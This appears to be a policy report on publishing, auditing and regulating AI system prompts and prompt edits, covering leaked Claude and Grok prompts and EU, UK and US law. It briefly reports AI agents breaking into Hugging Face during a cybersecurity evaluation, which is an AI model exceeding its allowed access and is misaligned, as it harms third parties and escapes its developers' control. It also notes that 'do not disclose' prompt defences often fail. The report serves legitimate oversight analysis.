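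The usual security advice is to keep passwords and other secrets out of prompts and have ordinary software enforce the important limits. If Northline's booking system releases a passenger's details only after that passenger logs in, publishing the prompt gives an attacker very little. Bookings protected only by a sentence in the prompt are at risk even if the prompt stays secret. This answers much of the security objection, but not the case of the waived fee. Northline could make that rule safe to publish by asking for a death certificate, but many grieving passengers would prefer an unpublished rule that didn't require one.

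Publishing prompts could also reveal products to competitors too early, because a company may add instructions for a new tool before announcing it. The text itself can be valuable. OpenAI wrote the instructions behind ChatGPT's study mode with teachers and scientists, and a rival could easily copy that work.

Companies do sometimes copy each other's prompts. Patsakis and colleagues compared prompts from different companies and found that half of the five-word sequences in a prompt for Tencent's programming assistant, CodeBuddy, also appeared in the prompt for Cline, another programming assistant. The sentences stating each assistant's identity differed only in the name. Cline is open source, so its makers had chosen to let people read its code. The overlap shows that a competitor may reuse a good prompt, but it doesn't show that Cline lost any customers as a result.

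The most serious objection is that companies would move sensitive instructions into training or filters, where nobody can read them. Outsiders would then know less than before, and companies would have a harder time reversing their mistakes.

Anthropic's experience gives some reason to doubt that publishing prompts leads companies to take material out of them. The nine Anthropic prompts that Neumann and colleagues collected in July 2025 averaged about 11,700 characters, or roughly 2,000 words, and five that Patsakis and colleagues examined a year later averaged 3,080 words. But Anthropic chose to publish its prompts, and a company forced to by law might behave differently.

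### How secret unpublished prompts are

Many companies can't keep their prompts secret, though these objections assume they can. Patsakis and colleagues studied 407 prompts from 62 companies, and only 31 of the prompts were official releases. The prompts came from four public collections, one of which more than 65,000 GitHub users had bookmarked by July 2025.

Of the 62 companies, 35 had at least one kind of defence against hostile users in their prompts. Most of these relied only on telling the model not to disclose its instructions. That evidently failed, but the sample can't show how often it fails, because a prompt that stayed secret would not be in the collections.

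The people best placed to exploit a prompt, such as fraudsters and competitors, are also the most likely to look for a leaked copy, so secrecy works better against ordinary users than against them. Secrecy still has some value, because leaks can come late and a company that changes its fraud rules every week may stay ahead of them. A small firm like Northline may attract nobody's interest, so its prompt could stay private for years.

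Leaked text is a poor substitute for publication. Patsakis and colleagues could not verify whether most of their files were accurate, complete or correctly dated. Publishing a prompt also makes the company accountable for wording that it could dismiss as a fabrication if it had only been leaked.

### Four ways to disclose a prompt

Companies don't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing.

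| Form | Who can read the text | What it protects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Everyone, on release | Nothing in the prompt | People who want to evade a rule can read it |
| Publication with redactions | Everyone can read most of it on release | Fraud rules, security details and unannounced products | The company may black out whatever embarrasses it |
| Delayed publication | Everyone, after a fixed period such as 30 days | Product launches and urgent fixes | A bad edit may be over before anyone reads it |
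| Confidential filing | A regulator or an independent auditor | Everything, as far as the public is concerned | Nothing happens unless the reader notices a problem and acts |

Full publication would have exposed WhatsApp's instruction about regulators at once. If redactions were allowed, WhatsApp might have blacked it out as legal guidance, so someone outside the company would need to check each redaction. Delayed publication would have postponed the discovery by a month, which matters little for a long-lasting instruction. Under confidential filing, the outcome would have depended on which agency read it. A data protection authority would probably have objected to a line that steered people away from such authorities, while an agency looking for dangerous capabilities might have passed over it.

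Delayed publication is less useful for short incidents. With a 30-day delay, the public would have read Grok's South Africa instruction a month after the incident. They would still have learned its wording, which xAI left out of its statement.

Lin and colleagues favour a form of confidential filing. They accept that secrecy is partly legitimate, because it protects companies' designs and makes some attacks harder. A company would submit its prompt to independent auditors before release, and the public would learn only whether the company had earned a certificate. A company that failed would receive a detailed report on what to fix.

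A certificate covers only the prompt the auditors read. xAI edited its prompts so often in July 2025 that a certificate issued on a Monday could have been of little use to users by Friday. The auditors would have to read every important edit, or the certificate would have to lapse when the prompt changed.

Combining these forms of disclosure would remove some of their weaknesses. A company could publish most of its prompt on release, file the complete text with a regulator, and disclose the redacted parts once the reason for hiding them had passed. The regulator could check the redactions, while anyone could read the rest.

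### Whether the published text is the real one

Publishing a prompt can mislead readers if the text is incomplete, as Grok's was in July 2025. Willison read the published prompt and guessed that two lines had caused Grok's antisemitic replies, one about distrusting the media and the other about politically incorrect claims. The guess was reasonable, but two days later xAI blamed instructions that were missing from the published text.

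Patsakis and colleagues measured a similar gap for Claude. They compared five published prompts with leaked versions for the same models.

| Average of five Claude prompts | Published | Leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 3,080 | 20,215 |
| Share about safety policy | 34.5% | 8.9% |
| Share about tools and how to use them | 17.1% | 57.2% |

Most of the published wording reappeared in four of the five leaked files, which suggests those leaks were at least partly genuine. The extra text in the leaks was mainly about tools, and Anthropic's archive leaves out tool descriptions, so the absence of that text from the archive isn't evidence of deceit. These proportions are approximate, because the software that sorted the text agreed with a check in only 35 of 48 cases.

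Someone who read only the published prompts would think that safety takes up about a third of Claude's instructions. If the leaked files are accurate, the true share is under a tenth, although those files are longer and contain more words about safety, roughly 1,800 against 1,100 in the published prompts. The reader would also miss most of the instructions about how Claude uses its tools, where a harmful edit could easily go.

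A published prompt needs some proof that it is the complete text the model receives, such as a signed technical record or an inspection of the company's servers. Without that proof, people can still use the published prompt to catch a company in a contradiction, but a prompt with no visible problems is weak evidence that nothing is wrong.

### What would show that publication causes harm

The survey participants worried about security, but their answers don't show how large the risk is. A company could estimate it by asking two groups of testers to get its chatbot to break the same rules and giving only one group the prompt. If 5% of testers succeeded without the prompt and 15% with it, about 140 people in each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. The company should also give a third group whatever leaked version is in circulation. If those testers did as well as the group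 with the official text, publication would add little risk.

Companies could also publish the prompts for some products before others and compare the results. A rise in successful fraud or blocked requests in the first group, without a similar rise in the second, would be evidence of harm. The comparison would have to run for several months because the announcement itself would attract people who wanted to test the chatbots' limits.

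If a competitor copied a published prompt and used it to take customers, that would be evidence of commercial harm. To check whether companies were hiding instructions elsewhere, a regulator could look for lines that were removed from a prompt but that the chatbot kept following. There may be an innocent explanation, since a newer model may not need an instruction that an older one did. The regulator would need the company's training and filter records to tell the difference.

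## What the law already requires when a prompt changes

The main AI and online safety laws in the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States do not require companies to disclose, test and approve every edit to a system prompt. Some apply to certain edits, depending on the harm the edit could cause and the kind of service the chatbot is part of.

Two hypothetical edits to a popular chatbot's system prompt help show which changes each law covers. The partisan edit adds an instruction to favour one party before an election. The weapons edit deletes an instruction never to help with biological weapons.

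### The EU's code for the most powerful models

The EU's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most powerful models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) sets out one way to do this. Signing the Code is optional, and a company can withdraw at any time, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. A company outside the Code must still comply with the Act. According to Chan's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Commission expects such a company to explain how its own measures comply, for instance by comparing them with the Code's.

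The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Under the Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must prepare a Model Report for the EU's AI Office. Under Measure 7.1, the report must include the system prompt and state the principles the model should follow, how it should rank conflicting instructions and which topics it should refuse. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets a summary at most, and the summary need not include the prompt.

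The Code refers to "the system prompt" as if each model had only one. Chan gives the example of Grok 4, whose chat product and API use different prompts. xAI tells Grok to take a non-partisan view when someone demands a one-sided answer to a subjective political question, but only in the chat prompt. Chan argues that a signatory should supply the prompts for all its own products that use the model, because the AI Office could not judge the safeguards from just one of them. The signatory would leave prompts written by customers such as Northline out of the report, since it cannot foresee them. This is a researcher's interpretation, and the AI Office may prefer a narrower one.

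Neumann and colleagues concluded that the Code does not require a record of prompt versions, a change log for prompts or a new evaluation when a prompt changes. The Code indeed has no rule specifically for prompts, but a prompt edit could meet the general triggers in Measure 7.6 for updating the report.

A signatory must update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for accepting the model's risks "has been materially undermined". This could happen, for example, through a material change in the model's capabilities, its tendencies or what it can do in its surroundings. The Code lists further training, new tools and extra computing power as possible causes, but the list is not exhaustive, so a prompt edit could also be one. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before releasing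 the change.

Under the Code's glossary, one model can have many versions, including versions with different safety measures. This makes it harder for a company to argue that editing a prompt doesn't change the model. An instruction not to help with biological weapons is a safety measure, so deleting it arguably creates a new version. Even then, the deletion would trigger an update only if the company's case for safety had depended on that instruction. A company that relied mainly on training and filters could say that its case was still valid.

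The partisan edit is less likely to qualify. Under the Code, signatories have to assess the risk of harmful manipulation and should consider democratic processes, among other subjects. But the Code concerns risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a crude instruction to favour one party would also work on a much weaker model.

For edits below this threshold, the AI Office may see the prompt only occasionally. A signatory generally has to send an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months, including the information required by Measure 7.1, which covers the current prompt. The update's change log records changes to the report, not to the prompt. A report every six months could have missed most of the versions of Grok's prompt that xAI used in July 2025.

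The AI Office may learn more after serious harm. A signatory must send a first report within 10 days of learning that its model was involved in someone's death, or within 15 days if it was involved in serious harm to health. It must later explain the causes, including the inputs that led to the model's answers. If a prompt edit contributed, the signatory should say so.

The AI Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, come closer to regulating changes, because they require companies to have procedures for managing them. Those rules do not apply yet, and they would not normally cover an ordinary chatbot.

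### The Digital Services Act and Grok

The EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their systemic risks every year. They must also do so before releasing any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks, which include illegal content and harm to children, mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections.

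This list covers the partisan edit much more clearly than the Code does, but the word "function" leaves some doubt. If X gave Grok the ability to alter photographs of real people, that would be a new function, whether X did it by editing a prompt or adding a tool. An instruction that changes how an existing chatbot talks about a political party may not count as one, even if it affects more people.

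Grok has become the main test of this duty. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could ask it to undress real people in photographs, including children. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, cites an estimate that Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item".

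X may have regarded Grok as a separate product. Vergnolle concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it either way. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation that covers whether X should have assessed the risks before releasing Grok's functions, and the case was still open in early December. Nobody has shown that a prompt edit caused the images, so a decision against X might establish that the duty to assess risks covers integrated chatbots without clarifying which prompt edits it covers.

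The duty will soon cover a second large chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to receive this status (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). If OpenAI released another update as sycophantic as the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, the Commission could ask whether the company had assessed the effects on users' mental well-being. OpenAI might answer that a change of personality does not count as a function.

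The Digital Services Act requires companies to publish their risk assessments and the results of outside audits, but they can remove confidential information. It does not require them to publish prompts. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) describe these documents as legalistic, lengthy and often hard to understand. Their publisher built a search tool to help people use the documents. The Commission can ask for the documents behind an assessment, which companies must keep for three years, and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

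### The UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's Online Safety Act has the wording that best fits prompt edits. A service must carry out a new risk assessment before making "any significant change to any aspect of a service's design or operation". A system prompt is an aspect of how a chatbot operates, so a company would have trouble arguing that prompts fall outside this duty. It could more easily argue that a particular edit is not significant. Guidance from Ofcom, the regulator, tells services to consider factors such as whether a change affects a large share of users or a vulnerable group such as children.

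The assessment covers illegal content and, for services that children are likely to use, content harmful to them. The partisan edit would normally involve neither, so the company could make it without a new assessment. The weapons edit might require one, because the Act's list of illegal content includes terrorism offences. The company must keep a written record that Ofcom can demand, but the Act does not require outside approval of the change. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

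Ofcom opened an investigation into X in January 2026 over sexualised images that Grok had produced, in part to examine whether X had updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to the service. As in the EU case, this concerns the release of Grok's image functions, and a finding about them would not automatically apply to prompt edits of a few words.

The Act also leaves out some chatbots. It mainly covers services where people share content with one another and services that search several websites. A chatbot that does neither may not be covered, and Northline's help chat almost certainly isn't. In February 2026, the government said it would extend the rules on illegal content to all AI chatbots.

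### "Substantially modified" in three US states

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. All three require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) has been in force since January 2026.

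A prompt edit is unlikely to count as a substantial modification under SB 53. The law defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including any used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications." Editing a prompt adds nothing to that total. SB 53 does not define "substantially modified," but it requires each developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue to explain in its published safety framework how it decides whether a model has been substantially modified. A developer could choose to count major prompt changes, though the law doesn't require it to.

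Even if an edit did trigger a report, users might not learn much from it. The report must give the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses, general restrictions on its use and a few similar facts. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The weapons edit could be relevant to such an assessment, but the partisan edit could not, however many people it influenced.

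SB 53's incident rules have a similar gap. A developer must report unauthorised modification of a model's weights if it results in death or injury. The unauthorised edit to Grok in May 2025 did not change the weights, so this rule would not have applied even if someone had been hurt. The law also protects safety staff who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law itself, but it would not protect an engineer who reported the partisan edit.

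An older California law applies to a broader range of changes. According to the digest of SB 53 in California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the older law covers any "substantial modification" to a generative AI system or service. A chatbot is a system, so a large prompt change might qualify. But the developer then has to publish documentation about its training data, which a prompt edit would not change.

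SB 53 may matter more because it makes companies' own promises enforceable. A large developer that breaks its own published framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's attorney general can seek. OpenAI's commitment to authorise, document, test and approve software changes for its more dangerous models would become binding if the company included it in the framework it publishes under this law, though the risk of a penalty gives companies a reason to promise less.

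New York's Governor signed the final version of the state's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same trigger as California's law and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It also lets a new state office consider "additional reporting or publication requirements". The office might use this power to require notice of important prompt changes without a new law, but it would have to show that the requirement served the Act's purpose of keeping frontier models safe.

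Companies that only build on other firms' models are not frontier developers, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. The New York law would therefore impose no duty on Northline, even if it rewrote its assistant's prompt every day.

Illinois also does not define a substantial modification, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Unlike the other two laws, the state's SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor assesses the company's internal controls and checks whether it has followed its framework, and the company publishes the report with redactions. An auditor could examine prompt controls if the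 framework included them, but would have little reason to look into political slant.

The start date for transparency reports in Illinois is less clear. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the paragraph on these reports gives no later date, but McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026) puts the start in 2028. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and the maximum penalties are the same as in New York, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, far below the European maximums.

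### Federal purchasing rules and the White House Accord

The US government has more influence over the chatbots it buys. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first is truth-seeking, which includes acknowledging uncertainty. The second is ideological neutrality, which means developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can easily see them.

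A vendor can show that it meets the neutrality principle by disclosing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or other documents. In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies, issued a memorandum on how to apply the order. Neumann and colleagues note that the memorandum's minimum requirement is general documents such as model cards, which usually leave prompts out. Agencies may ask for more, including the vendor's own prompts and any that another firm has added. The memorandum does not specify how to test a prompt's effects or provide a process for recording later versions.

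The partisan edit would therefore breach the neutrality principle, but the vendor would not have to report it before release. If the agency found out, it could cancel the contract. The order tells agencies to write contracts that make a vendor pay for removing its model if the vendor breaks the principles and does not correct the problem within a reasonable time.

The order is also aimed at vendors, which limits its use in a case like America.gov. If a White House official had told the government's chatbot to avoid questions about the 2020 election, the answers might have conflicted with the truth-seeking principle, but the companies that supplied the models would not have broken their contracts.

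A newer commitment, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, may eventually cover prompt changes at the largest companies, which signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (which now owns xAI) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

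Those standards would be a natural place to require change logs and sign-off for prompts, since both are internal controls. Nobody outside the process can tell yet whether they will. The Accord is voluntary, so a company that ignored the standards would not break the Accord's own law. But if it told the public that it was following them, the FTC could act against it for deceiving consumers.

### Liability after a harmful change

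People harmed by a prompt edit may be able to sue the company even if no law required it to test the edit. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier. It applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants have to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless.

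Manufacturers could traditionally avoid liability by showing that the defect did not exist when they first sold the product. Under the revised directive, that defence fails if the defect comes from a software update within the manufacturer's control, or from the manufacturer's failure to provide an update needed for safety. A company that edits its chatbot's prompt from its own servers controls the change, so it could hardly defend itself by arguing that the chatbot was safe at launch.

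Suppose Northline shortens its prompt and deletes the instruction to give injured passengers the emergency number first. A passenger follows the assistant's other advice, gets help late and suffers a worse injury. The passenger could argue that the edit made the software defective. Northline might reply that the assistant only gave poor information, which the directive does not treat as a product in itself. Courts will have to decide how to distinguish software from information. A passenger who accepted a voucher and lost a refund would have no claim under the directive, because it covers injury, property damage and lost data but not purely financial losses.

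The directive also makes records more important. If a claimant presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to hand over relevant evidence, which could include the change log and test results. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. The company can use these records in its defence if it tested an edit carefully, but the claimant can use them against it if it released the edit despite failed tests.

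Products on the market before 9 December remain under the 1985 directive. Courts may therefore have to decide whether a chatbot launched in 2024 has changed enough to count as a new product. A single prompt edit probably would not be enough.

US liability law varies from state to state. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot's design to go forward. The ruling did not establish that the design was defective.

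California's suit against OpenAI goes further in one respect, because it concerns safeguards before any product reached the public. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). The suit does not involve a prompt edit, and the state has not proved its allegations. If the state wins, lawyers could make a similar argument about a prompt change that a company released after its own testers raised doubts.

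Liability gives companies a reason to test, but it works poorly for the partisan edit. Each voter might receive a slightly slanted answer, and nobody could show a personal injury or trace a lost election to a sentence in a prompt.

### The US free-speech objection

A US law that made companies publish their prompts would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. Courts usually apply strict scrutiny to content-based laws that compel speech. The government must then show that the law is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest, and most laws fail this test.

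Commercial disclosure requirements can qualify for an easier test. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might owe other costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to disclose that possibility. A state can compel "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about a company's services if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and not unduly burdensome. Some lower courts have since accepted other purposes, such as telling shoppers which country their meat comes from.

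The Supreme Court limited this test in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed pregnancy centres, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice about free or low-cost abortions available from the state. The court held that the easier test did not apply, because the notice concerned the state's services rather than the centres' own, and because abortion was a controversial subject.

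The court decision most relevant to system prompts is *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024). A California law required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, and how they enforced their policies on them. The state called this transparency about a product. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that these requirements probably violated the First Amendment because they made companies reveal opinions on contested political questions. California later agreed not to enforce them.

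An AI company could say the same about its prompt. An instruction on how to answer politically loaded questions involves a political judgment, and publishing it would invite pressure to change it. Supporters of disclosure can reply that X had to describe its views in categories chosen by the state, whereas an AI company would only have to release text it already uses to run its product. They could compare the prompt to terms of service. The distinction is reasonable, but it might not save a rule aimed mainly at political instructions, because the Ninth Circuit looked at what the disclosure would reveal.

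A reporting requirement may violate the First Amendment even if the reports stay confidential. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online companies to write reports on how their designs might expose children to harmful material. The state could see the reports but did not plan to publish them. The court still held that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, because it made companies give an opinion about the harm and help the state decide what children should see. A law requiring AI companies to assess how a prompt edit might affect users' political views could be challenged on the same grounds.

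A requirement only to give notice of changes has better legal support. In 2021, Florida passed a law that required social media platforms to tell users about rule changes before making them and barred platforms from changing their rules more than once every 30 days. In 2022 another appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, found the notice requirement probably constitutional and the 30-day limit probably unconstitutional. The Supreme Court set that judgment aside in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) because the lower courts had not examined the law's full range of applications. The Eleventh Circuit's reasoning is therefore no longer binding, but it suggests that a state law requiring notice of prompt changes would be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than one limiting how often companies can make them.

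*Moody* also gives companies a new argument. The Supreme Court said that choosing and arranging other people's posts for a feed can be protected expression. It did not decide whether a chatbot's answers are protected, and the judge in *Garcia* declined to hold at that early stage that they were. If courts do protect those answers, they may also be more suspicious of laws that control the instructions behind them.

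The First Amendment objection is weaker against the other parts of the proposed duty, because requirements to run tests, keep an internal log or get a colleague's approval mainly regulate what a company does. A testing requirement would be more vulnerable if the state dictated which political answers passed. The government also has more freedom as a buyer, so a contract that requires a vendor to show its prompt is easier to defend than a general law.

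A lawsuit over California's training data law may produce a more direct precedent. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing among other things that it compels speech. A federal disclosure law such as the Beyer bill would face the same argument.

### The four questions side by side

None of these laws requires all three steps: publishing the changed prompt, testing it before release and having a second person approve it. UK law covers the widest range of changes, but it requires only a risk assessment for them. Under the EU Code, a regulator receives the prompt itself, but companies may not have to send a new copy after each edit.

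| Law or commitment | Does a prompt edit trigger it? | What must happen before release? | Who sees the result? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, if the edit undermines the company's case for accepting the risks | A full risk assessment and an updated report | The AI Office; the public gets a summary at most | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |
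| EU Digital Services Act | Possibly, if the edit amounts to a function with a critical impact | A risk assessment | The Commission; the public later sees an edited version | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| UK Online Safety Act | Yes, if the change is significant and the service is covered | A new risk assessment on illegal content and, where relevant, children | Ofcom, if it asks | 10% of worldwide revenue or £18 million |
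| California SB 53 | Very unlikely | If triggered, a transparency report | The public | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Very unlikely, unless the state adds reporting rules | If triggered, a transparency report | The public | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315, in stages from 2027 | Very unlikely | If triggered, a transparency report | The public, which also gets a redacted yearly audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
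| Executive Order 14319 and the 2025 memorandum | No, but a partisan edit can break the contract | Nothing specific to prompts | The agency, if it asks for the prompt | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |
| White House Accord | Unknown until the standards appear | Unknown | Outside auditors, at least in part | None of its own |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Only if the edit causes damage the directive covers | Nothing | A court, if someone sues | Compensation |

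## How a rule could sort changes by risk

Many laws that might apply to a prompt edit depend on a word such as "significant" or "substantially". The company is the first to decide whether its own edit qualifies, so it can avoid a test by calling the edit minor. But if the law treated every edit alike, an instruction to stop mentioning goblins would need the same paperwork as one about a presidential candidate, and a regulator that received thousands of such filings would read few of them.

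The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has had the same trouble with medical devices. It has been trying almost since 1976 to define which changes to a device require a new submission. Its 2011 draft caused such an uproar that Congress ordered the agency to withdraw it and start over, according to the National Law Review. For AI, Abraham and Bucknall found that existing frameworks rarely tie terms like "material change" to any measurable change in behaviour. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on computing power, but it applies mainly to fine-tuning and cannot sort prompt edits.

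### How four regulated fields do it

The FDA can authorise some changes before a company makes them. Suppose a firm plans to sell AI software that examines photographs of skin lesions, and to retrain it as new photographs arrive. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the firm can include a change plan in its application to sell the software. The plan describes the intended changes, how the firm will develop and test them, and what effects they may have. If the FDA authorises the plan, the firm can make those changes without a new application for each. The changes must match the plan and stay within the software's intended use, according to the news site Healthcare Dive.

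For software changes in general, FDA guidance has a company either submit the change to the agency or document it and keep the record, according to the law firm Finnegan (2017). An AI company could use a change plan for edits it makes repeatedly. For example, it might agree in advance to adjust the length of answers within stated limits and to test each adjustment on a fixed set of questions. The plan could hardly have included the goblin change, because the company would have had to anticipate it.

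Under UN Regulation 156 (2021), an approval authority certifies a carmaker's system for managing software updates, including changes to configuration parameters. The certificate lasts up to three years. The carmaker must record every update's purpose, the functions it may affect and confirmation that it passed its tests. If a modification affects the vehicle's technical performance or the documents behind its approval, the carmaker must notify the authority, which can accept the modification or demand another test report. Drivers must be able to find out beforehand what a wireless update will change. If an update fails, the car must be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

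EU law lets trading firms approve their own algorithms but specifies how they must do so. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires someone chosen by senior management to authorise each new algorithm and each "substantial update". The firm must test the algorithm away from the live market, set limits on its orders in advance and be able to cancel all the firm's unexecuted orders immediately. Before the firm makes any material change to its live trading systems, a designated person must review it, and larger changes need a more thorough review. The firm must record when it made each material change, what the change was, who made it and who approved it.

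The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding document from the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, defines a material change as any change that could affect how an algorithm behaves, how risky it is or whether it complies with the rules. Applied to prompts, that definition would cover nearly every change, since companies edit prompts to alter behaviour. ESMA also warns that a series of small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested.

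FedRAMP used to make cloud companies ask permission for significant changes. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) describes this as one of the largest incentives for companies to build separate versions of their services for the government. FedRAMP's *Significant Change Notification* (2026) sets out the replacement, which companies can already adopt and which becomes compulsory in stages from 2027:

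- Routine changes, such as ordinary fixes in a regular development cycle, need no notice.
- For "adaptive" changes, such as adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing federal data to new services, the company notifies its government customers within 10 business days afterwards.
- For "transformative" changes, such as an AI feature that uses federal data in a new way, it gives notice 30 and 10 business days before starting and again after finishing.
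- In an emergency, it can make the change first and supply the paperwork and assessment later.

The company classifies its own changes, but it must keep records of how it did so and show them to FedRAMP on request. Each notice must also name the person who approved the change. Most prompt edits would probably count as routine.

| Field | Approved in advance | Notified | Logged |
|---|---|---|---|
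| Medical AI software | The change plan, and changes outside it that need a new submission | No separate submission for changes in the plan | Changes that need no submission |
| Vehicle software | The carmaker's update process | Changes affecting the vehicle's performance or approval documents | Every update |
| Trading algorithms | New algorithms and substantial updates, by someone inside the firm | Changes in how systems function, to the firm's own traders, compliance staff and risk staff | Every material change |
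| Government cloud services | A move to a different certification class, which needs a new assessment | Adaptive changes afterwards; transformative changes before and after | How the company classified each change |

Bank regulators are moving in the same direction as FedRAMP. The European Banking Authority's *Draft Regulatory Technical Standards* (2026), which cover the models banks use to estimate credit risk, would let banks simply notify regulators of many changes that now need prior approval. Banks would still need approval for fundamental changes, such as redeveloping a model.

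These regulators can be less strict about later changes partly because officials have already authorised the medical device, certified the carmaker or assessed the cloud service. In the United States and the EU, nobody licenses a general chatbot before its launch, so a rule for prompts there would have no official starting version to compare changes with. The nearest substitute is the last version the company itself fully tested.

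### Three triggers for AI systems

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing the word "material" with three triggers, each with its own obligation.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals on a fixed safety test, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full evaluation |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large, fixed set of questions | Update the documentation |
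| Component | A change to a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing rule, tool, computing budget or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period |

The component trigger needs no judgement about importance, because it applies whenever the prompt changes. The company must run a test to find out whether the other two triggers apply. A drift test can also miss a narrow edit. Grok's February 2025 instruction concerned only whether Musk and Trump spread misinformation. If only two of a thousand test questions had touched on that subject, the overall result would hardly have changed, but the component trigger would still have applied.

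Abraham and Bucknall don't try to settle which behaviours matter or where the thresholds should be. They also warn that companies may tune their products to the test. Suppose a chatbot with a new prompt fails 30 of the 1,000 questions in the safety test. Engineers could add instructions that fix those 30 answers, and the score would recover even if the chatbot still mishandled similar questions outside the test. Regulators could change the questions regularly, or let qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. Abraham and Bucknall expect these measures to reduce the problem but not remove it.

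### An illustrative rule

The illustrative rule below combines the component trigger with a quick automatic test and FedRAMP's treatment of emergencies. Its numbers are placeholders that a regulator would have to replace after studying real edits.

| Tier | Which changes | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Every configuration change | Automatically save the old and new versions, the time, the author, the reason and the chosen tier |
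| Review | Changes that touch safety, politics or vulnerable users, or that alter the substance of more than 5% of answers on those subjects in the quick test | Also test those subjects thoroughly, get approval from someone other than the author and publish a short notice on release |
| Notice | Review-tier changes to a product with over 10 million monthly users that remove a safety instruction or alter more than 20% of those answers | Also send a regulator the change and the test results five working days before release |
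| Emergency | Changes needed to stop harm that has already begun | Get a second person's agreement and release at once, then complete the other steps within three working days or withdraw the change |

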